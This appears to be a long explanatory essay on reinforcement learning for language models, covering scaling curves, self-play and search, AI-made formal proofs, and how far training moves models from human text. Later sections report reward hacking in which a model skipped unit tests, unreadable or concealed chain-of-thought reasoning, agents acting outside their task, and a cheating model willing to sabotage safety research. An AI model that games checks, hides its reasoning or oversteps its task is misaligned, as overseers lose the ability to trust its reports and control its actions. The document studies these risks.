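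Ord suspects that, because of the lack of information, a model becomes very good at the tasks it practises but gains little elsewhere. The results of Cheng and colleagues partly fit this. Practice on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse.

### Measured returns to more computation

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with computation. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU being the type of chip that trains most AI models. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems with answers a program can check. They held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps. The share of successful attempts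 followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cₘ is the amount of computation at which a run has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of runs, B was about 2. With that value, a run has made 80% of the possible gain at twice Cₘ and 99% at ten times Cₘ, after which more computation adds almost nothing.

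The paper's best combination of techniques, ScaleRL, had a performance ceiling of 0.61, higher than that of four recipes other developers had published. In a single training run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. A developer can thus use a cheaper run to judge whether a longer one is worth paying for.

The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and letting the model write longer attempts also raised it. A much larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much computation for reinforcement learning, though its pretraining took more. Spending more computation on pretraining therefore appears to reduce the amount needed for later learning from experience. These ceilings are weak evidence for or against Silver and Sutton's larger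 claim, because each applies to one model practising on one fixed set of problems, while the agents they envisage would keep encountering new problems.

Results from 2026 leave open how soon the curve flattens. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of their runs with Qwen. The straight line rises by the same amount each time computation doubles and never levels off. The two fits were nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, almost twice the original computation. The model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that practised mathematics and coding began to level off. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta has reported straight-line gains in training scores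 for its Muse Spark model. The successful forecasts in both studies extend to only two or three times the computation used to fit them, so they don't show what a hundredfold increase would bring.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to compare two ways of improving o1, the company's first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much computation while it answered raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart, which includes o1's successor o3, fits this estimate, as scores rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Combining this with older estimates of the value of pretraining, Ord concludes that computation for reinforcement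 learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next.

The bit count does not by itself explain such a slow rise. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation for the same progress, its curve would start later on a logarithmic scale but climb just as steeply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on charts without full scales, and that better algorithms can change them. In runs much smaller than OpenAI's, the ScaleRL curve rises more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model. If the slope doubled for frontier models too, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100.

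Ord also argues, independently of those slopes, that reinforcement learning makes models more expensive to use. Much of the gain comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one comparison of two Claude models, and customers pay for that length with each use. Epoch AI agrees but expects the extra cost to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase would disappear in about two years or less, though a developer at the frontier would still pay the full price for each new ability when it first appears.

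### Reinforcement learning's share of training computation

The first reasoning models needed very little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computation for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased its computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold from o1 to o3. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from training after pretraining.

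Grok 4, released in July 2025, was an early sign that reinforcement learning was coming to use as much compute as pretraining. Its developer, xAI, said it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that this was ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as for Grok 3. Ord reads a chart from the launch as showing about equal compute for the two stages. In November 2025, he judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal amounts but were probably close.

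The evidence for 2026 is mostly second-hand. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more computation than pretraining the base model. Composer is a specialised coding model, so this ratio may not hold for general models. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. A reasonable guess is that reinforcement learning takes about half of the training computation for recent frontier models, but the companies rarely publish the figures that would confirm it.

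The larger reinforcement learning's share of training computation, the more a further increase adds to the total. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore expected only another jump or two before gains of this kind began to require much more total computation. The early gains cost so little that developers had almost no financial reason to decline them. Later gains require chips that could be used for pretraining, which may sometimes be a better use of the money. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has solved the problems that held back its pretraining and can now scale it up again.

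Splitting computation evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning also reduces the demand for human text. If half of Grok 4's computation went into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining would have used about 29 trillion tokens, compared with 41 trillion if it had taken all the computation. But Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same computation, so nearly all the information available to such a model in training would still come from text.

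## Exceeding human performance through self-play and search

The usual claim is that a model trained to imitate people can't do much better than they do unless it learns from its own results. The clearest evidence comes from board games, where a program that ignored human games beat every program that had learned from them. In mathematics, however, models that began by imitating text have also surpassed the experts.

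### Why imitation has a ceiling, and when it does not

The ceiling follows from the loss that imitation minimises. If people choose each action a with probability h(a), and the model gives it probability p(a), the average loss is

L = H(h) + KL(h ‖ p)

H(h) measures how unpredictable people's choices are, and training cannot change it. The second term is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the human ones. A perfect imitator therefore makes each mistake exactly as often as people do. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that even reliable expert data may limit the systems that learn from it.

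But a developer can use a finished imitator in a way that removes some of the mistakes. Lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, makes the model favour its most probable choices:

p_τ(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

Suppose people find the best move in a chess position 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over six other moves, at 10% each. A model trained to imitate them copies those proportions at a sampling temperature of 1. At 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. The effect is like a majority vote among the players, whose errors differ and so cancel out. *Transcendence* (2024) tested this on a transformer that learned chess only from games by players below a chosen rating. The model played better than the best of those players, but only at low temperatures.

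A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most players make. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the model will fall for it nearly every time at a lower sampling temperature.

A model trained by imitation can also combine what different people know. No mathematician has read all of the mathematical literature, but a language model may have trained on much of it and can apply a method from one field to a problem in another. It is unclear how much a model can achieve this way, because a new combination of known methods can itself be a discovery.

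### How search and self-play remove the ceiling

DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned the board game Go from expert games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and began with random moves. It improved through self-play, training in which a system produces its own opponents or problems, combined with a search through possible continuations. Each round has five steps:

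1. A neural network receives a position and outputs a probability P for every move, along with an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to 1.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulated continuations from that position. At each point a simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average result found so far for that move and U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits:
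 U = c · P · √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)
3. The search turns its visit counts into new move probabilities, π. Moves that held up under examination have collected the most visits.
4. The program plays by these probabilities until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, z, recorded as 1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network to lower
 l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)
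 plus a small penalty on large parameters. A new network that wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best one takes over the production of games.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The search finds a reply that refutes the first move, so that move's average result falls and the second move receives 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Training then raises the network's probability for the second move from 10% toward 75%, its share of the visits. In the next round, the search starts from this better guess and uses its simulations to look further ahead.

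The term with π has the same form as the loss in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that plays better than the network does alone. As the network improves, so does the search, and the network can keep improving until searching no longer finds better moves. The comparison with actual winners keeps the network's estimates tied to the rules of the game.

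### AlphaGo Zero against programs that learned from people

Silver and colleagues reported that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. It then beat AlphaGo Master, which had first learned from human games, by 89 games to 11.

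| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, as a starting point | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | None | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Without search, the 40-day network had a rating of only 3,055, so more than 2,000 points of its strength came from searching during play.

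The 100–0 result exaggerates the harm done by human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In separate tests, two design changes each added about 600 points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, though it kept some hand-written features. Its 60–0 record shows that a program can start from human games and still far surpass people, provided it then learns from self-play.

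The best-controlled comparison used two networks of identical design. One learned to predict moves from games on an online Go server, and the other learned by self-play for three days. On a separate set of professional games, the first predicted 54.3% of the moves and the second 49.0%. But the self-taught player was winning their matches within 24 hours of starting training. Predicting human moves is a different objective from playing well, because a move that differs from the professional's counts as an error even when it is better.

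Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in a way that partly resembled human play. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. It learned "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses a similar algorithm without game-specific knowledge. In its first published chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program.

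However, a program that is superhuman on average can still have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a self-taught program similar to AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using a strategy that strong human players could learn and repeat. The strategy led to positions that KataGo had seldom met in its games against itself, so it had never learned to handle them.

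### From games to language models

Text is harder to search than a game. A position in Go has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and usually no rule determines who won. Three systems from 2024 and 2025 dealt with these problems in different ways.

AlphaProof applied search to formal mathematics, where the rules are exact. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It treats each proof step as a move and a completed proof as a win. DeepMind first pretrained the network on code and mathematical text, then had it practise on about 80 million formal problems that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical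 Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, did without the search. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, and went directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A program gave each answer a reward r for a correct result and the required format, and training used the difference from the group's average:

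A = (r − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct one gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, but R1-Zero's starting model could already solve some problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers, a kind of majority vote that also helps an imitator, raised the final score to 86.7%. DeepSeek also tried tree search but reported little success, because the space of possible texts was too large and it was hard to train a network to score unfinished answers.

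R1-Zero still practised on problems that people had collected. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model invent its own. One language model alternated between proposing small programming puzzles and solving them. A puzzle might give a program and an input and ask for the output, give the output and ask for an input, or give examples and ask for the program. Running the code checked both the puzzle and the answer. If the model solved a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward was

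r = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise 0

so the best puzzles were difficult but solvable. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this raised the average score on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Its combined average was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size that had learned from human-selected problems. The "zero" in the title refers to this practice stage. The model had already learned language, programming and a good deal of mathematics from human text.

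### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, so solving them could not show that a model had gone beyond what mathematicians collectively knew. Solving open problems can show this, and AI systems solved many of them in the autumn of 2026.

In October, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof and some of the others have Lean certificates. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) describes this problem in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Mathematicians had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

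The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on nearly all inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

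On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. He made the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written proof checkers accepted it. This proof took more human work than most of OpenAI's results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's account that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

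Developers have published little about how they trained these models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, describes training on a mixture of internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". This is the usual sequence of imitation followed by other methods. It is not publicly known how much of the later training was reinforcement learning, or whether the model PSI used was trained the same way.

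The proofs rely heavily on human work. PSI traces its proof to ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from the Quanta report, finds that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. One would expect this from systems that learned from the mathematical literature and combined its methods on a scale no person could. But some results also contain constructions with no obvious human precedent. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code".

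The 2026 proofs are good evidence that a developer can surpass human experts while keeping text pretraining, and they do not support dropping it. Rewarding correct results during training probably contributed a lot to the proofs, which would make them evidence for changing the training signal. Nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributed without the training details.

Mathematical systems trained without human text might still overtake today's models, much as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Master in Go. AlphaGo Master started from human games and was the strongest player in the world until it lost to AlphaGo Zero, which had seen none. Getting started is harder in mathematics, though. A Go game between two random players produces a winner, so a system can learn from the first game, while random symbols almost never form a valid proof of an interesting theorem. A system without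 human text could begin with trivial theorems and work upward, but it would also need a way to decide which theorems are worth proving. Human mathematics currently guides that choice, and it also supplied the problems that today's systems became famous for solving.

### Which tasks have a reliable check

The proofs have led some people to expect similar progress elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The range of tasks this includes depends on what counts as a definite test.

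A useful definition is that a domain is verifiable if an automatic check agrees with what people actually want, and a developer can afford to run it for millions of attempts. Self-play with search demands something more, a simulator that gives the exact consequence of each move. By this definition, domains differ in degree:

| Domain | Available check | Does passing mean success? | Time for one result |
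|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules | Yes | Minutes or less between programs |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Usually seconds, longer for huge proofs |
| Software | Unit tests, speed, crashes | Only for the behaviour that the tests cover | Seconds to hours |
| Laboratory science | An experiment | Often, within measurement error | Hours to years |
| Business strategy | Profit or market share | Hard to tell, since luck and rivals also matter | Months to years |

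Formal proof comes close to chess in that a program can check the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes to check the 17-million-line proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A new theory would not have a statement that experts had already vetted.

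Software only partly meets the definition. A test can show that a sorting function sorts a given list, but not that the code is secure, easy to maintain, or what the customer wanted. Progress should therefore be fastest on tasks such as speeding up a program without changing its output, where the check covers nearly everything that matters.

Laboratory experiments can often check a model's answers reliably, but they are slow and expensive. A developer could train the model on a simulation of the laboratory instead, but the model would then learn whatever scores well in the simulation, including behavior that works only because of the simulation's errors. Checks on business strategy are slow, expensive and unreliable, because a company cannot replay the same year with a thousand different strategies and a good decision can lose money.

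The competitive pressure on developers to replace imitation with measured rewards therefore varies with the product. It is strong for a company selling a coding agent and much weaker for one selling strategic advice, where human examples and judgement remain the best available guide. AI research lies somewhere between the two, because a program can measure success at some of its tasks, such as writing fast code and lowering a loss, but not at others, such as choosing research directions.

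### What happens when the check is imperfect

Reinforcement learning makes any attempt that passes the check more probable, even if it passes without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model trained on coding problems with unit tests. The model learned to earn the reward without solving the problem, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing software skip them.

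Harder problems make this worse, for a reason that a small calculation shows. Let q be the probability that an attempt really solves the problem and e the probability that it fools the check. The share of rewarded attempts that are false is

e / (q + e)

With e at 0.1% and q at 50%, only 0.2% of the rewards go to false solutions. If the problem is so hard that q is 0.01%, the share rises to 91%, and training mostly teaches the model to cheat. So a check that works well on problems people can solve may fail on problems beyond human ability, which are the ones that make self-improvement attractive. Lean mostly avoids this because its e is close to zero, which helps explain why the most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics.

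A perfect check can still leave out something people care about. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid even if nobody can follow it. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote in October that almost nobody yet understood any of OpenAI's proofs.

Learned rewards are easier to exploit than a proof checker. DeepSeek avoided them when training R1-Zero's reasoning, because it expected the model to find their weaknesses during large-scale training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They treated the scores of one reward model as the truth, trained a second reward model to predict them, and then selected answers that scored well on the second. As the selection became stronger, the true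 score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the experiment. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls, while the score on the imperfect reward keeps improving.

This makes the imitative starting point useful in practice, because the penalty that keeps a model close to its pretrained version limits d and so can stop training before the gains turn into losses. But holding the model close to human text also leaves it less free to find methods that nobody has written down. A developer with a reliable check can relax the penalty and keep the gains. If the check is unreliable, the developer has a commercial reason to stay closer to imitation.

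## How far reinforcement learning moves a model from human text

Current reasoning models train so heavily on their own attempts that it may no longer be useful to call them imitators. Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, to see how differently the two versions write and whether the later version solves problems the earlier one cannot. Most of the models tested differ little from their earlier versions in either respect, but there are exceptions, and frontier companies probably use far more reinforcement learning than the published experiments did.

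### Two measures of distance

The KL divergence measures how differently two models write. Let the trained model p write a text x, and divide the probability it gave that text by the probability the pretrained model p₀ would have given it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over everything the trained model writes:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = average of log( p(x) / p₀(x) ), over texts x that p writes

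The KL divergence of the trained model from the pretrained model is 0 if both write the same texts equally often, and it has no upper limit if the trained model keeps writing texts the pretrained model would almost never write.

A large gain in ability may require only a small divergence. In Byrnes's made-up example, training after pretraining raises the chance of a correct proof from 0.1% to 30%. The smallest divergence that allows this is 0.3 · log(0.3/0.001) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.999), or about 1.5. The divergence would be the same if a model always chose one particular token that it used to choose 23% of the time.

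The other measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes one of them easy for the model but the other impossible:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
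|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to a customer who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems than the pretrained model when both are given many attempts. A pretrained model that catches up with more attempts could already find the solutions, and training mostly made them more likely.

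### Evidence that the change is shallow

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on olympiad-level mathematics and tested it on 821 problems it had not practised:

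| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Allowed many attempts at a 30-problem mathematics contest, another model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 problems, while its starting model solved the same 19 and four more. Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 very hard problems from a different test. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25.

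They attribute this to the number of possible texts, which is too large for a language model to explore at random. The model mostly generates text that pretraining made probable, and attempts far outside that range tend to be nonsense and receive no reward. Adding a small KL penalty did not preserve the model's range. The score for one attempt stayed about the same, but the score for 128 attempts was much lower than without the penalty.

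The trained model's text also differs from the pretrained model's in few places. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small Qwen model whose score on contest problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through reinforcement learning. They had the pretrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the pretrained model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the pretrained model's score to 18.4%. They also nearly doubled the length of the solutions, because each one changed the text from which the pretrained model continued. Forcing the pretrained model only to begin with "Alright", as the trained one does, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered the score to 4.5%, so the trained model had learned more than a verbal habit.

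The model's parameters also change little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same to within a small tolerance, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers attribute most of the difference to reinforcement learning's use of text close to what the model already writes. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons of behaviour, because the changed parameters were spread across nearly the whole network and small changes in them can have large effects.

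Some of the measured gains have little to do with reasoning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from. When the length limit was tight, most of the change in score came from whether a model finished its answer within it. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yue and colleagues allowed far more attempts, so even this small figure may include problems the starting model could solve if given more.

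### Replies from longer training

Nvidia's ProRL models are the best-known counterexample. Their developers trained them for much longer than usual and reported that the models solved problems the starting model failed even with many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include four of ProRL's developers, tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* with up to thousands of attempts per problem, and found that longer training added some new abilities but removed more. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one type of graph-colouring puzzle, the first version got 96% right in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the first version kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts.

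Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment in which researchers knew everything the model had learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens for the harder strings. The model learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which it had never seen done in pretraining. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved many within 16 attempts.

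The same study compared reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation improved the model faster at first and then levelled off. The imitating model copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas reinforcement learning made steps less probable if they were more common in failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simplifying logic circuits.

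*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar gain on a practical task, writing formal specifications for programs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, so it can complete chains of them that it could not before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem even once in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds on 36% of single attempts. Measured by pass@k, the model has gained a new ability,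 although it has learned no new kind of step.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. The results for ProRL fit this poorly. On two tests, Wu and colleagues found that the model's range widened partway through training but ended narrower than it began. The type of task may matter more than the length of training. Gains beyond the starting model are most likely where pretraining gave the model useful skills but little practice in combining them. Outsiders can't check whether this holds for the strongest models, because the leading American companies don't release their pretrained versions.

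### Drift in written reasoning

Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its chain of thought readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way from a pretrained model, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and its reasoning was often hard to follow. OpenAI's o3 wrote stranger text, using and sometimes repeating words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" in senses that readers could not work out.

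Researchers disagree about why o3's reasoning departs from ordinary language. Some words changed meaning during reinforcement learning, but the long repetitions seem to come mostly from safety training that OpenAI added afterwards. Many others, including DeepSeek's later R1 and Qwen's models, reason in much more ordinary language. Some researchers conclude that o3 was unusual. Others suspect that the developers of the readable models trained the reasoning to look normal. Companies seldom disclose whether they do this.

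DeepSeek did disclose it for R1. It first fine-tuned the model on readable examples and then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek tested a reward for keeping reasoning in one language on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, scored about the same in mathematics, and scored slightly lower in coding. The coding loss is a measured example of a safety tax, which is the capability, money or time a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read, so the commercial incentive favoured the safer choice in this case.

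Training a model to produce reasoning that overseers can rely on could reduce its performance much more. A model can write entirely in English and still use words in private senses or leave out what decided its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which a model's answers depended little on its written reasoning after training. On those tasks, training the model without any written reasoning improved its accuracy about as much as training it with written reasoning. Rewarding the chain of thought could also give a model a direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it, a risk that DeepSeek's test did not measure. Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning itself for this reason.

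### Whether human values survive hard objectives

Even a model that reasons in plain English may not keep the values it absorbed from human text. Pachocki distinguishes two ways of instilling good behaviour. A developer can reward it directly, but the model may then behave well only in situations that resemble its training. He gives the example of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents refrained from manipulating people but still took other actions outside their task. A developer can also draw on the good behaviour in the pretraining data. Pachocki worries that such a model learns to rationalise under hard objectives, which he thinks probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

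In Anthropic's persona selection model, human text has a more lasting influence. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Rewarding an action therefore also strengthens the kind of character who would take it. Anthropic found evidence for this when a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also became willing to sabotage safety research, as a generally dishonest character might. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. Anthropic leaves open whether the account will hold as companies do more training after pretraining.

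The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how both views could be right. Training that fully maximises average reward minus β times the divergence gives each text x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where r is the reward. Suppose the pretrained model writes honest attempts 10,000 times as often as a deceptive shortcut. If both earn the same reward, honest attempts remain 10,000 times as common, however weak the penalty. But if the task is so hard that only the shortcut passes the check and earns a reward of 1, training multiplies the shortcut's relative frequency by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 the model takes the shortcut 1.5% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it does so 69% of the time. Human habits can thus persist on ordinary tasks and fail on hard ones.

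Some developers now leave out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in the experiment with 450 steps. Without it, the model's starting point in human text has a lasting effect only because training ends before reward overrides it, or because the model never tries the actions that would earn more reward.

### Stopping partway

The published measurements show models moving away from human text gradually, with no threshold at which they stop being imitators. Behaviour can still change sharply in places, since halving β in the example turned a rare behaviour into the usual one. A developer who wants to stop partway therefore has to choose a limit and test the model's behaviour on hard tasks near it.

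A cap on KL divergence is an obvious way to limit how far training moves a model from human text, but it treats an opening "Alright" and a decision to deceive alike if they are equally improbable under the pretrained model. The cap's effect also depends on which model serves as the reference. ProRL periodically resets its reference to a more recent version of the model being trained, so the total distance can grow even if each stage stays within its limit.

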